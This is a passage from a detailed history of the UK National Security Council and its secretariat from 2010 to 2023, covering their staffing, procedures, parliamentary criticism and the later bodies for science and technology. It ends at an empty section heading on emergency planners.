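# The UK National Security Secretariat: its creation with the National Security Council in 2010 and its reorganisations since

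## The creation of the Council and its secretariat, 2010 to 2016

The National Security Secretariat is the team of officials at the centre of British government that prepares the work of the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers, chaired by the prime minister, that decides national security policy. The secretariat drafts the Council's agenda, collects papers from government departments and checks that departments have carried out ministers' decisions. The National Security Adviser, the prime minister's principal adviser on national security, heads the secretariat. David Cameron created the Council and the post of adviser on 12 May 2010, the day after he became prime minister. Later prime ministers reorganised the secretariat several times.

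Those rearrangements matter because many dangers are not the responsibility of any single department. A new technology is a typical case. The people who first understand the risk may work in a laboratory, an intelligence agency or the energy ministry, and someone has to decide that it deserves the prime minister's time.

### Security policy before 2010

The full Cabinet is too large and too busy to settle most questions, so prime ministers pass them to Cabinet committees, smaller groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, runs these committees through secretariats of officials. The department grew out of defence planning. Arthur Balfour formed the Committee of Imperial Defence in 1904, and its staff became the basis of the Cabinet Office in 1916 (*10 years of the National Security Council*,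 Civil Service Quarterly, 2020).

The Joint Intelligence Committee also works from the Cabinet Office. Its members agree an assessment of what the intelligence shows, for instance about another state's weapons, and others decide how to respond. This separation became sensitive after the Iraq war, when Lord Butler's 2004 review stressed that assessment must stay independent of policy.

Under Gordon Brown, prime minister from 2007 to 2010, one ministerial committee covered national security, international relations and development, and another covered civil contingencies, meaning emergencies such as floods. Officials' responsibilities were also divided. David Omand, who became Security and Intelligence Coordinator after the attacks of September 2001, told Civil Service World that he and his successor, Richard Mottram, had looked after intelligence and homeland security but not defence and overseas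 policy (Ross, 2010).

Critics disliked the informality even more than the split. In the mid-2000s, ministers had taken decisions in small groups with little written down, a practice usually called "sofa government". A former senior intelligence official quoted in Civil Service Quarterly had found it hard to tell what decisions ministers were taking, if any. Bob Ainsworth, Labour's last defence secretary, thought the new government was changing the presentation more than the substance. He had some grounds for this, since Brown's committee already brought the main ministers together with the intelligence agencies and the head of the armed forces. Mottram told Ross that the appointment of a National Security Adviser was a bigger development than the Council itself.

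### The plan from opposition and the version Cameron built

The Conservatives had worked on the idea for several years, largely under Pauline Neville-Jones, a former head of the Joint Intelligence Committee. *A Resilient Nation*, which they published in the run-up to the 2010 election, proposed a Council to replace both of Brown's committees, and a group of permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each department) to prepare its business. A secretariat under a National Security Adviser would have two directorates, one for external affairs and one for security and resilience. It would draw up strategy, brief ministers and monitor progress, and departments would take back any work of carrying out policy.

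Emergency planning did not fit that rule, because the Civil Contingencies Secretariat did a great deal of practical work. The Conservatives therefore wanted a separate National Resilience Team to take over that work, with three units covering critical infrastructure and crowded places, emergency preparedness, and cyber security. Under this plan, officials dealing with technological threats would have worked alongside the emergency planners, outside the secretariat.

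The announcement on 12 May gave much less detail. The UK government's *New National Security Council established* (2010) named Sir Peter Ricketts, until then the top official at the Foreign Office, as National Security Adviser and left him to establish the structures. The Council met that day. The government's *National Security Council convened* (2010) lists nine ministers and seven officials as attending, with the heads of all three intelligence agencies among the officials. The Council heard briefings on Afghanistan and then on domestic security.

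Ricketts did not set up the separate resilience team. The first secretariat had both the emergency planners and the cyber specialists inside it, and the emergency planners stayed until a later government moved them out. The main source for this first arrangement is a memorandum to the Iraq Inquiry, the public inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war. In it O'Donnell and Ricketts, in *Statement from Sir Gus O'Donnell and Sir Peter Ricketts* (2011), explained that the secretariat came from a merger of two Cabinet Office directorates, Intelligence, Security and Resilience on one side and the Foreign and Defence Policy Secretariat on the other. (Gus O'Donnell was Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant.) It employed around 195 people in five teams:

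- Foreign and Defence Policy, with about 25 staff
- Strategy and Counter-terrorism
- Security and Intelligence
- Cyber Security and Information Assurance
- Civil Contingencies

Two deputy national security advisers ran the secretariat's work, one responsible for defence and foreign affairs and the other for intelligence, security and resilience. In 2010 this division followed the boundary between the two old directorates almost exactly, so the merger united the staff mainly by giving them a single head, Ricketts. Later prime ministers have redrawn the division more than once.

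The secretariat was also meant to shrink. O'Donnell and Ricketts expected spending cuts elsewhere to raise the foreign and defence team's share of the staff to between 20 and 25 per cent. If that team stayed at about 25 people, the whole secretariat would have fallen to between 100 and 125, and no later figure is close to that range.

European and global economic business stayed outside the National Security Secretariat and kept its own secretariat. The Joint Intelligence Committee's staff also remained separate. In *National security planning should be an important part of any party's preparations*, Devanny and Harris (2014) think this was probably because of the memory of Iraq.

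### Who sat on the Council

By the time of the memorandum the Council had eleven members. Cameron chaired it, with Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, as his deputy. The others were the foreign, home, defence, energy and international development secretaries, the chancellor, the chief secretary to the Treasury, the security minister and Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister. The energy secretary was now a member, though under the May 2010 announcement he was to attend only when required. The business secretary, whose department was responsible for science, was not yet a member but had become one by early 2016.

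Three sub-committees handled narrower subjects. The largest, on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, had eighteen ministers and covered terrorism, other security threats and emergencies. Only six of the ministers could attend when it discussed intelligence. Another sub-committee, with seven members, dealt with nuclear deterrence and security. William Hague, the foreign secretary, chaired the third, on emerging powers, and Cameron chaired the other two.

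The full Cabinet also limited the Council's authority. The Council could consider the questions leading up to a military intervention, but O'Donnell and Ricketts wrote that the full Cabinet would settle the policy.

### One item through the weekly cycle

Chinese investment in Hinkley Point C, a planned nuclear power station, shows how a question about infrastructure and technology could move up through government. Mark Lyall Grant, the third National Security Adviser, described the first and last steps in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, the MPs and peers who scrutinise this part of government (*Work of the National Security Adviser*, 2016). The steps in between follow the standard procedure.

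Officials were the first to examine foreign investment in critical infrastructure, through an infrastructure security group chaired by one of the deputies, and they passed the serious cases up. When an MP asked at what point an energy problem became a security problem, Lyall Grant said he was not aware of a specific definition. The officials in the group used their own judgement to decide which cases were serious enough.

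The item then needed a place on the agenda, which the secretariat drafted after talking to departments and the prime minister agreed. Places were scarce because the Council usually discussed two subjects at a meeting and normally met only when Parliament was sitting. That left perhaps seventy places a year for subjects ranging from Afghanistan to floods.

The lead department, here Energy and Climate Change, would then write the paper setting out the advice, while the secretariat made sure that other departments with an interest had their say and tried to settle disagreements. On contentious questions, the secretariat could also advise the prime minister directly, through the National Security Adviser.

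The Joint Intelligence Committee would supply an assessment if the subject called for one. The way it chose its subjects changed in 2011, after Ricketts and the committee's chairman reviewed the system. The Cabinet Office's *Supporting the National Security Council (NSC)* sets out their recommendations. The assessors should follow the Council's agenda and timetable as closely as possible and take their tasks from the officials who prepared the agenda, but remain free to give early warning on other matters. For a new technology, that freedom was the important part, because ministers would not put a danger they had not heard of on the agenda. The reviewers also wanted significant assessments to identify their policy implications, which is slightly at odds with the rule that the committee makes no recommendations.

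The paper then went to NSC (Officials), a weekly meeting chaired by the National Security Adviser and attended by permanent secretaries, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the intelligence heads and the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee. These officials discussed papers before the Council did, and could conclude that a matter did not need to go to ministers. They also met during parliamentary recesses, when the Council normally did not.

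Ministers had an hour to meet, usually after Cabinet. They heard a short presentation on each paper and then discussed it. In the Hinkley case they concluded that the investment was a good deal for the country. According to a government account published by UK Parliament, the minutes of a normal meeting recorded the conclusions and named the departments responsible for each. Ministers could also settle business by letter.

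In the last stage, the secretariat followed up with departments. It would chase those that were slow to act, but it could not do the work for them. O'Donnell and Ricketts made clear that departments were responsible for delivering policy, and Lyall Grant told MPs and peers the same five years later, when he called the job "mainly a co-ordinating one".

### Cyber security, the exception

Cyber security was the only technology risk with its own team in the secretariat. The Conservatives had complained in opposition that most people disregarded the threat of cyber attack. By 2015 cyber attack was in the top tier of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking that officials redo every two years, scoring each risk for likelihood and impact. Lyall Grant mentioned another factor, how much protection was already in place. The argument for more money was that cyber attack was a serious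 threat and defences against it were weak. When an £860 million programme ended in 2015, the government replaced it with £1.9 billion over five years.

Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP on the joint committee, doubted that such a ranking could be relied on much. Cameron had warned in his foreword to the 2015 strategy that no government can predict the future, but half of each score was a prediction. Officials put a nuclear attack in the second tier because they thought it unlikely. Lewis's objection is strongest for technologies with no track record, where an estimate of likelihood is closest to guesswork. Cyber attack was easier to rank because, as Lyall Grant pointed out, companies were already losing data every month.

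The cyber officials were also partly an exception to the rule that the secretariat only co-ordinates. Lyall Grant said that one of his teams advised companies on their defences, and by late 2014 the secretariat reportedly included CERT UK, the national computer emergency response team. The emergency planners were another exception, since they ran COBR, the system of crisis meetings.

When Lord West, a former security minister, asked where government discussed the risk of Chinese equipment in telecoms networks, Conrad Bailey of the secretariat named the same infrastructure group that had handled Hinkley, which would refer the question to the Council when necessary. The group dealt with foreign investment in infrastructure, so a technology that involved neither foreign investment nor infrastructure had no obvious committee of officials to consider it first.

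### Changes under Darroch and Lyall Grant

Kim Darroch, previously Britain's ambassador to the European Union, succeeded Ricketts in 2012, and Lyall Grant came from the United Nations to replace Darroch in 2015. All three were diplomats. Lyall Grant admitted that cyber was a relatively new area for him and that he relied on experts on his staff.

The senior posts changed more than the teams. Powerbase's *National Security Secretariat*, a wiki page compiled largely from official staff lists, names Julian Miller and Oliver Robbins as the two deputies from July 2010. By March 2013 there was a third, Hugh Powell. In November 2014 Powell covered foreign policy, Miller covered defence, nuclear matters and strategy, and Paddy McGuinness covered intelligence, security and resilience. By March 2016 there were again two deputies, McGuinness and Gwyn Jenkins, a serving brigadier who covered conflict,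 stability and defence.

| Date | Staff | Teams or areas of work | Deputies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 195 | Foreign and defence; strategy and counter-terrorism; security and intelligence; cyber; civil contingencies | 2 | O'Donnell and Ricketts |
| Late 2014 | 180 | Foreign and defence; security and intelligence; cyber; CERT UK; civil contingencies | 3 | Powerbase |
| Early 2016 | About 200, of whom about 50 in civil contingencies | Foreign and defence; security and intelligence; cyber; civil contingencies | 2 | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy; deputies from Powerbase |

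The 2014 row needs some care. Powerbase takes the 180 staff from a parliamentary written question and the five directorates from a paper by Devanny and Harris for the Institute for Government, a think tank. The institute's own summary, *The National Security Council*, gives no headcount but describes the secretariat as much bigger than the Cabinet Office's secretariats for domestic and for European business, which is consistent with a figure of around 180.

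Devanny (2016), in *Could Theresa May's appointment prompt a rethink of how Whitehall does national security?*, wrote that the secretariat had been "pared back over time". This fits the numbers for 2014 but hardly those for 2016, unless the total in the first months was well above 195. The secretariat's composition is more informative than its size. By late 2014 two of the five directorates dealt with cyber security, and the team with "strategy" in its name had gone, although Miller kept the word in his title.

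In 2015 Lyall Grant persuaded Cameron to publish the National Security Strategy and the defence review as one document, to show that the review followed from the strategy. The combined document contained 89 commitments, down from more than 200 in 2010. Six joint units followed, in which departments worked together on subjects such as counter-terrorism and United Nations peacekeeping. In April 2016 the Attorney General, who already attended regularly, became a full member of the Council, according to a ministerial statement republished on Parallel Parliament.

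### Strategy or coordination

People who had attended the Council's meetings tended to like it. Iain Lobban, a former director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, called it "one of the best things this government has done", because it turned the mood of a meeting into tasks for each organisation. The government said in a December 2011 statement (Parallel Parliament, 2011) that the Council had proved its worth in the Libya crisis, but conceded that it needed economic analysis earlier in planning and a quicker way to evacuate British citizens.

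Criticism of the Council also began with Libya. The National Security Adviser's *Libya Crisis* (2011) lists a ministerial sub-committee for the conflict with officials' groups beneath it, and the ministers met 62 times. It seemed to the joint committee that crisis management had taken over the Council. In a March 2012 report, summarised in UK Parliament's *Joint Committee publishes review of the National Security Strategy 2010* (2012), the committee complained that the Council had failed to discuss the security implications of the eurozone crisis or Scottish independence.

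A year later they were harsher. They questioned how much the Council added to the Cabinet committees it had replaced, according to UK Parliament's *National Security Council risks losing focus on long-term strategy* (2013). They had also found that the Ministry of Defence restructured the army and its reserves without any discussion at the Council. This is the critics' strongest evidence because it is a matter of fact, whereas whether a discussion is "strategic" is partly a matter of taste.

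David Richards, who had attended the Council as Chief of the Defence Staff, thought his colleagues confused strategic subjects with strategic thinking. He said they talked about Russia or Libya and believed that this was strategy, when they were discussing policy goals. Lyall Grant told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2016 that since the last election the Council had discussed China, Russia, India and Turkey, and had discussed the defence review four times. Only the sessions on the review answer part of Richards's complaint, because he had never denied that ministers talked about countries. Devanny and Harris made a better defence of the Council, arguing that the prime minister sets the agenda and that Cameron had wanted a body that took decisions and saw them through. Another prime minister could use the same committee for longer-range questions.

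Observers disagreed about whether the secretariat itself had the capacity to raise such questions. Matt Cavanagh, an early critic, argued in The Spectator that "arbitrary headcount restrictions" had hampered attempts to strengthen it, and that the Council never imposed its authority on the 2010 defence review. The Institute for Government also doubted that the staff could challenge departments effectively. Margaret Beckett, who chaired the joint committee, suspected that the headline staff number overstated the secretariat's strength, because it included groups such as the emergency planners, who had existed before 2010 and had simply moved under a new label. Lyall Grant agreed, but maintained that 200 people were enough for a co-ordinating job and that the longer-term thinking did happen there, with help from the planning units in the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence.

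Lord West doubted that officials with daily crises to manage would find the time to spend weeks on a single question, as he remembered Brown's National Security Forum could. The Forum was a panel of outside experts, some of them Nobel prize winners. When Theresa May replaced Cameron in July 2016, Devanny suggested that outside advice of that kind could again bring new perspectives to the Council.

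## One official in two top jobs and the attempt to join up policy, 2016 to 2021

When Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, she was the only minister who had sat on the Council without a break since 2010, as Devanny noted at the time. She kept the Council, which continued to meet most weeks. Oliver Letwin, who had handled emergency planning and the follow-up to the 2015 defence review for Cameron, left the government. Devanny expected the National Security Adviser to take on extra work as a result.

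In 2017 that post went to Mark Sedwill, who had spent four years as the top official at the Home Office, most of them with May as his minister. He told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2019) that he did the job differently from his predecessors because he had run a big department. They had always travelled with the prime minister, but he left much of that to his deputy, Christian Turner, and concentrated on changing how departments worked together.

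### The combined posts

In 2018 Sedwill stood in for the Cabinet Secretary, Jeremy Heywood, who was ill. In late October he permanently succeeded Heywood, which also made him head of the civil service, and he remained National Security Adviser. He told the joint committee that he now had "essentially" a single job.

Sedwill defended his combined role partly by precedent, saying that most earlier cabinet secretaries had dealt with national security and that Gus O'Donnell's portfolio had been even bigger. In *Mark Sedwill’s three hats*, Devanny (2019) agreed that the Cabinet Secretary's post had long involved national security, since it grew out of efforts to manage the First World War. But the history also weakens Sedwill's argument, because security and intelligence had had their own co-ordinator since 2001, Cameron's reform had added foreign and defence policy to that job, and Sedwill was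 now combining the larger job with two others.

He put more weight on Brexit. Leaving the European Union required every department to work together, and he was applying national security methods to the preparations, chairing meetings on them in COBR at least a couple of times a week. He expected the arrangement to last only for that period.

Lord King of Bridgwater, a former defence secretary, thought it "absolutely impossible" to do both jobs in such a turbulent world. He asked where the Cabinet Secretary was if Sedwill was in India. Sedwill replied that he had flown there and back overnight, and that he attended every meeting of the Cabinet and the Council. That settles the question of attendance, but Devanny's objection about the time an adviser needs between meetings is harder to answer. One senior official had previously worked on national security full time. It now had part of Sedwill's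 time and the separate work of two deputies, the same number as before. Devanny accepted that a full-time adviser with less ability or less access to the prime minister would be no improvement, but he saw no reason to assume that May would have picked one.

### More work for the deputies

Sedwill responded to worries about his workload by saying that he had a strong team. One deputy national security adviser covered international affairs and the other covered national resilience and security. He had kept both posts despite a proposal to cut them to one. He had no single deputy as Cabinet Secretary. If an urgent meeting came up while he was abroad, another member of the team would step in. But he expected to take a central role in a crisis as serious as the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

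From 2017 the deputies' responsibilities also included the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund, a budget that several departments shared for work in unstable countries. In 2018 the government decided to have a ministerial committee oversee its cross-departmental funds and to merge the funds' secretariats into one Funds Unit. For most other subjects, the National Security Secretariat had to rely on departments to pay for what ministers had decided.

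Sedwill also brought the secretariat closer to the Economic and Domestic Secretariat, its counterpart for home affairs. The two secretariats worked together on trade policy, international agreements and preparations for Brexit.

### The Fusion Doctrine

After the 2017 election, the Council decided to keep the 2015 strategy and commissioned a narrower review of the means to carry it out. Sedwill led the review, which had twelve projects on subjects from cyber security to ports. The Cabinet Office published the results in March 2018 as the *National Security Capability Review*. Its main idea was the "Fusion Doctrine", which required officials planning for a security goal to consider everything the state could use, including regulation, trade, aid and social policy as well as soldiers, spies and diplomats. The doctrine drew on the lessons of the Iraq Inquiry.

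For each of the Council's priorities, officials would first set out British interests and objectives, then the situation and how it was likely to develop. Only then would they work out what Britain could usefully contribute, given the money available and how allies and adversaries might react. Under Cameron, the lead department had written the paper for ministers. Now one senior official, the "senior responsible owner", was accountable both for the options that went to the Council and for carrying out the strategy afterwards. *Fusion Doctrine One Year*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, describes these officials as "three-star", roughly the rank of a director general, and says they came from across the departments. According to a Cabinet Office answer in Parliament, a National Security Strategy and Implementation Group supported each of them.

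The secretariat was to hold them to their plans mainly through regular reviews. Each year the Council would assess threats, resilience and opportunities in a "posture review", and the results would feed into departments' business plans. Sedwill was also building evaluation into the cycle. Although the Joint Intelligence Committee does not recommend policy, its assessments would cover whether a plan was on track against its milestones, which is quite close to judging policy.

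None of this gave the secretariat authority over the departments. The responsible officials' job was to co-ordinate, and RUSI's *The UK National Security Capability Review and the Fusion Doctrine* saw the new reliance on named individuals as a sign that earlier attempts to change the culture had largely failed. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a member of the joint committee, had heard promises of joined-up government many times. He argued that departments would always put their own political problems first, and that a serious reform would transfer budgets to a separate national security department. Sedwill thought such a department would become isolated, when the aim was to involve the Treasury and the business department as much as the Ministry of Defence.

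Julian Lewis had the opposite worry, that fusion would go too far and extend to budgets. He argued that because the 2018 review had to be cost-neutral, every extra pound for security would come out of defence. Sedwill replied that defence made up more than 60 per cent of a total of about £58 billion and that no money had moved from defence to security.

When asked for results, Sedwill cited the response to the Salisbury attack, a strategy for Africa and the work on organised crime, but he conceded that sceptics could say some of this would have happened anyway. Salisbury is weak evidence that the doctrine changed how officials worked, because the attack came in March 2018 and, by his account, they had completed the review only at the end of 2017.

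Under a less prominent part of the review, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser was to write a national security science and technology strategy through a science and technology sub-committee of NSC (Officials). This may have mattered more for new technologies, because it gave officials somewhere to consider those outside the infrastructure group's work. Ministers would still hear of a technology only if it reached the Council's agenda.

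### Afghanistan as a test of the system

Afghanistan was one priority, handled by the implementation group for South Asia. In October 2021 David Quarrey, by then the deputy for international affairs, described the group's work in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2021). The Council set the aim of staying in Afghanistan, and the group led both policy and contingency planning until April 2021. It considered how to support the political talks, under what conditions the British embassy could stay, and how to prepare for an evacuation, which military planners at the Ministry of Defence had been working on for years. The Joint Intelligence Committee thought the most likely outcome was a government dominated by the Taliban, and that civil war was less likely.

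On 14 April President Biden announced that American troops would leave. Quarrey then launched a process across departments and chaired 28 meetings before the evacuation in August. They covered the embassy, the resettlement of Afghans who had worked for Britain, counter-terrorism, help for the Afghan state and the political talks. Co-ordination therefore moved from the implementation group to a deputy at the centre when the subject became urgent, though the group still met in July and August. The system was built on named responsibility, but when Baroness Neville-Jones asked who had chaired the group in those months, Quarrey described its work without naming anyone.

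Kabul fell on 15 August, faster than the assessors had thought likely. Stephen Lovegrove, then National Security Adviser, called the evacuation a qualified success because the resettlement scheme had brought out between 7,000 and 8,000 Afghans, against an original estimate of 3,000. Margaret Beckett, still the committee's chair, wondered why the estimate had been so low when many more remained behind. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence had also disagreed in public. Lovegrove presented their differences as proof that officials had avoided groupthink, but fusion was supposed to produce a single agreed plan.

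### Frost's appointment and Lovegrove's

Boris Johnson succeeded May in July 2019. In June 2020 he announced that Sedwill would leave and that David Frost, his chief Brexit negotiator and a former diplomat, would become National Security Adviser. Frost was a political appointee, whereas every previous adviser had been a permanent civil servant. May asked in the Commons why the post was going to someone with no proven expertise in national security. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, answered that not all previous advisers had come from security backgrounds and that a prime minister should be free to choose.

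Gove had a point about expertise, since the first three advisers were all career diplomats, but the objection to a political appointee was stronger. The Institute for Government's *National security adviser* finds no rule against appointing one. However, the adviser had managed the heads of the intelligence agencies, which a special adviser could not do because special advisers cannot manage civil servants.

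Frost never took up the post. Johnson gave it to Lovegrove, the top official at the Ministry of Defence. Lovegrove started in spring 2021, around the time the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. The joint committee counted three years without a dedicated adviser, which is roughly right if the count starts when Sedwill began standing in for Heywood.

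### The Joint Committee's 2021 inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry into the national security machinery in January 2021. Its concerns came from its biosecurity inquiry the previous year, which had used Covid as a test case. Officials had ranked pandemics among the gravest risks for years, but the committee's biosecurity report, quoted in openDemocracy's *Parliament's security experts slate British government pandemic planning*, found that neither the Council nor the Cabinet Office took primary responsibility for biological security. One explanation, from a former Council official in UnHerd's *Britain's National Security Council is a joke* (2020), was that if ministers had no policy decision to take, there was "no particular reason" for an issue to come back to them. Officials could therefore rank a risk near the top without the Council discussing it.

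When Covid arrived, Johnson ran the response through new groups of ministers. Gove defended this in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2021) from July. He said that the Council dealt with strategy and horizon scanning, and that COBR was best suited to a single familiar emergency such as a flood, whereas the pandemic needed several groups making quick decisions at once. Lovegrove added that the health and environment departments did not sit on the Council. This was not much of an obstacle, because the prime minister could invite any minister who was needed, as Gove told the same hearing.

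Some witnesses were more favourable to the Council. Bronwen Maddox, director of the Institute for Government, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the Council and the post of adviser had worked, partly because the meetings were formal. That formality had lapsed. British Politics and Policy at LSE's *National Security Council* (2020) reported that Cameron and May had chaired meetings most weeks, but that Johnson had not called them regularly since winning the 2019 election.

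Lovegrove was reviewing the system during the inquiry. He told the committee in June, in *Written evidence submitted by Sir Stephen Lovegrove, National Security Adviser*, that "sub-strategies", each with a responsible official, would replace the implementation groups. A new team in the secretariat would develop strategy and monitor delivery, and a "Strategic Advantage Cell" would challenge the government's thinking. Beckett said the Integrated Review and the Fusion Doctrine seemed to say much the same thing, and Lovegrove largely agreed.

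His review also changed the meetings. Johnson would chair the Council 12 times a year, and other senior ministers would meet 12 more times without him as the National Security Ministers group. The committee compared this with a meeting in each of the 35 weeks that the Commons sat in 2021, and calculated that the prime minister would spend about 65 per cent less time on the Council and his colleagues about 30 per cent less. Johnson had not been keeping to the old rule of weekly meetings, however, so the real drop was probably smaller. At two subjects a meeting, the agenda would still shrink from about 70 items a year under Cameron to 48, with the prime minister present for only half of them.

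The committee's report, which UK Parliament published on 19 September 2021, called the new model "a retrograde step". Its members judged the decision to abandon the Council's structures during the pandemic a serious mistake, and the limited preparation for NATO's withdrawal from Afghanistan a systemic failure. The detailed conclusions, also from UK Parliament, include several that bear directly on new technologies:

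- The Council's agenda depended on departments raising topics, so a danger that no department saw as its own might never reach ministers.
- The business secretary had lost his seat, despite new powers over investment that threatened national security and the weight the Integrated Review gave to science and technology.
- Officials had removed the tiers from the National Security Risk Assessment in 2019 without telling Parliament, and it was unclear how the government now decided which risks came first.

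Gove and Lovegrove had argued that risk-based strategies tended to be static and reactive. Neville-Jones, who had planned the Council while the Conservatives were in opposition, replied that the risk tiers had at least been a clear guide to where the money should go.

The committee wanted the Cabinet Office to choose subjects for ministers itself, with a full-time adviser in charge and the business secretary back on the Council. It proposed a ministerial committee for national security risks and a chief risk officer in the Cabinet Office. It also wanted the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose analysts support the Joint Intelligence Committee, to give formal warning of hazards such as disease as well as hostile threats. It decided against asking Parliament to put the Council into law, because that might make it too inflexible. Ministers later created new bodies for resilience and technology.

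In October Lovegrove told the committee that the new arrangements were adequate, and that holding fewer meetings of the full Council would let it be more strategic while smaller groups of ministers did more. The government's formal reply, published on 9 December as the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *The UK’s national security machinery* (2021), did not end the dispute. Eight days later Beckett wrote to Johnson, in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Safeguarding the UK’s National Security* (2021), that he was still expected to attend 12 meetings a year. The government continued to show the committee the Council's agendas in confidence, but had refused requests for more detail on how it was carrying out the Integrated Review, calling such access "inappropriate". Beckett asked Johnson to chair the Council at least once a fortnight and to name a permanent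 chair for the ministers' group. She also asked what would happen if he disagreed with a decision the group took in his absence.

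## New bodies for technology, resilience and economic security, 2021 to 2024

Boris Johnson set up a second council, on science and technology, with himself as chair, while the joint committee was pressing him to chair the National Security Council more often. Over the next three years, ministers also moved part of the emergency planning work out of the secretariat and brought foreign investment screening into the Cabinet Office.

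### Technology in the Integrated Review

The technology council originated in the Integrated Review of March 2021, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*. The review treated the ability to develop and exploit science and technology as a measure of a country's power. Under a scheme called "own-collaborate-access", the government would pick priority technologies and decide how Britain should obtain each one. Owning a technology meant leading its development from discovery to large-scale manufacture, collaborating meant contributing something distinctive to work with other countries, and accessing meant acquiring the technology from elsewhere through deals. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, later suggested that the state's investment in OneWeb, a satellite company, was an example of access.

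The scheme helped officials decide which technologies Britain needed, and whether it could safely depend on suppliers outside its alliances. It was less useful to officials who thought a technology was dangerous in itself. The review mentioned disinformation, surveillance and automation, and promised new teams to scan the horizon and assess technologies. But its case study of AI was mostly about talent, investment and adoption, and only briefly mentioned ethics and regulation. AI policy stayed with the Office for AI, which two departments ran jointly.

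### The office and the technology council

Johnson's government announced the National Science and Technology Council on 21 June 2021, with the prime minister as chair. Vallance was to become National Technology Adviser and head a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office (Academy of Medical Sciences, *Prime Minister’s plans to make the UK a global science superpower*, 2021).

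Andrew McCosh, whose internal review had led to both bodies, was the office's director-general and also held the new post of deputy national security adviser for science and technology. His office was not part of the secretariat. Its deputy director, Louise Dunsby, explained in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022) that it was independent of the Cabinet Office's other director-general areas. At official level, the connection between technology strategy and national security therefore depended heavily on McCosh holding both posts.

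McCosh told the peers that no Cabinet committee had consistently considered questions of technological advantage, which had sometimes gone to domestic committees and sometimes to national security ones. He had looked at the White House's science office as a model, but it had no single Cabinet-level committee to which it could propose strategy. In March 2022 his own office had about 20 people and hoped to reach 45 by the end of 2023. The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, would send McCosh's team independent assessments of technologies, which the team would turn into proposals for ministers.

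A week later Vallance told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the new bodies should take only subjects that did not belong to a single department and were important enough to need a joint approach, and should send anything else back. In principle this filled the gap left by the narrow remit of Cameron's infrastructure group. It also created an overlap, because one of the office's four priority areas was national security and defence. A paper on engineered viruses, for example, could have gone to either council.

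Lord Rees of Ludlow, who had served on a Lords inquiry into extreme risks, asked how the new structure would help departments to act together, often urgently. McCosh gave the example of the 2021 AI strategy, which his office would turn into a delivery plan with a task for each department, but this answer was more about prosperity than danger. Stuart Wainwright, the director of the Government Office for Science, addressed the question more directly, but said only that he hoped the office could eventually help with biosecurity.

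The technology council had met once when Vallance gave evidence. By August 2022 it had met three times, and the Lords committee complained that the office had published nothing substantive, according to Research Professional News' *Otherwise “science superpower” will remain “just an empty slogan”, warns Lords report*. The committee wanted the next prime minister to make regular council meetings a priority.

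### Committees under Truss and Sunak

Liz Truss, who had sat on the technology council as foreign secretary, abolished it within three weeks of becoming prime minister, leaving technology without a ministerial committee of its own. Guernsey Press' *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022) reported that the number of Cabinet committees had fallen from 20 in October 2021 to six. According to the Institute for Government, Truss also merged the National Security Council with other foreign policy committees into a single Foreign Policy and Security Council.

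Rishi Sunak replaced Truss in October 2022 and restored the National Security Council. The update history of the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* (2023) shows new lists on 23 September and 3 November, so the Council was missing from the published list for just under six weeks. In a parliamentary answer on 8 November, the Cabinet Office described the Council's remit as including national security, foreign policy and trade strategy, with European trade assigned to a separate committee. Tim Barrow, who had succeeded Lovegrove in 2022, was National Security Adviser until 2024.

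Sunak's way of running committees had a drawback for technical subjects. Under Johnson, civil servants had sat at the table and joined the discussion instead of leaving ministers to speak from their briefs. Thomas wrote in *What Rishi Sunak’s cabinet committees reveal about how he will govern* that this practice seemed to have disappeared, which he called a backward step. He also warned that small strategy meetings could leave out ministers whose departments the decisions affected.

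Sunak brought back the technology council as well. In February 2023 he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its secretary of state became one of the council's deputy chairs. The Science and Technology Framework gave the council the job of reviewing the list of critical technologies every year, with "a high bar to major change".

The Office for Science and Technology Strategy is harder to trace after the new department's creation. The College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community* (2025), an official handbook, does not mention it in the entries for the secretariat, the technology department or the Government Office for Science. The guide lists the technology council among the sub-committees that the secretariat supports. An office outside the secretariat had served the council in 2022, so the secretariat began supporting it at some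 point in the following three years.

The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2023) gives the arrangement in December of that year:

| Committee | Chair | Members listed | Technology secretary | Business secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Prime minister | 10 | Yes | No |
| National Security Council (Nuclear) | Prime minister | 7 | No | No |
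| National Security Council (Europe) | Prime minister | 5 | No | No |
| National Security Council (Resilience) | Deputy prime minister | 6 | No | No |
| National Security Council (Economic Security) | Deputy prime minister | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| National Science and Technology Council | Prime minister | 11 | Yes, as a deputy chair | Yes |

Seven of the technology council's eleven members also sat on the National Security Council, so each body probably knew what the other was doing. The security minister was not among the seven. The resilience committee was close to the risk committee that MPs and peers had asked for in 2021. Neither the technology secretary nor the health secretary was a regular member, though the chair of any committee could invite other ministers.

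An official worried about a new technology could now take it to at least four committees, depending on whether they presented it as a threat from another state, a weakness in the economy, a possible emergency or a scientific opportunity.

### Dividing the emergency planners

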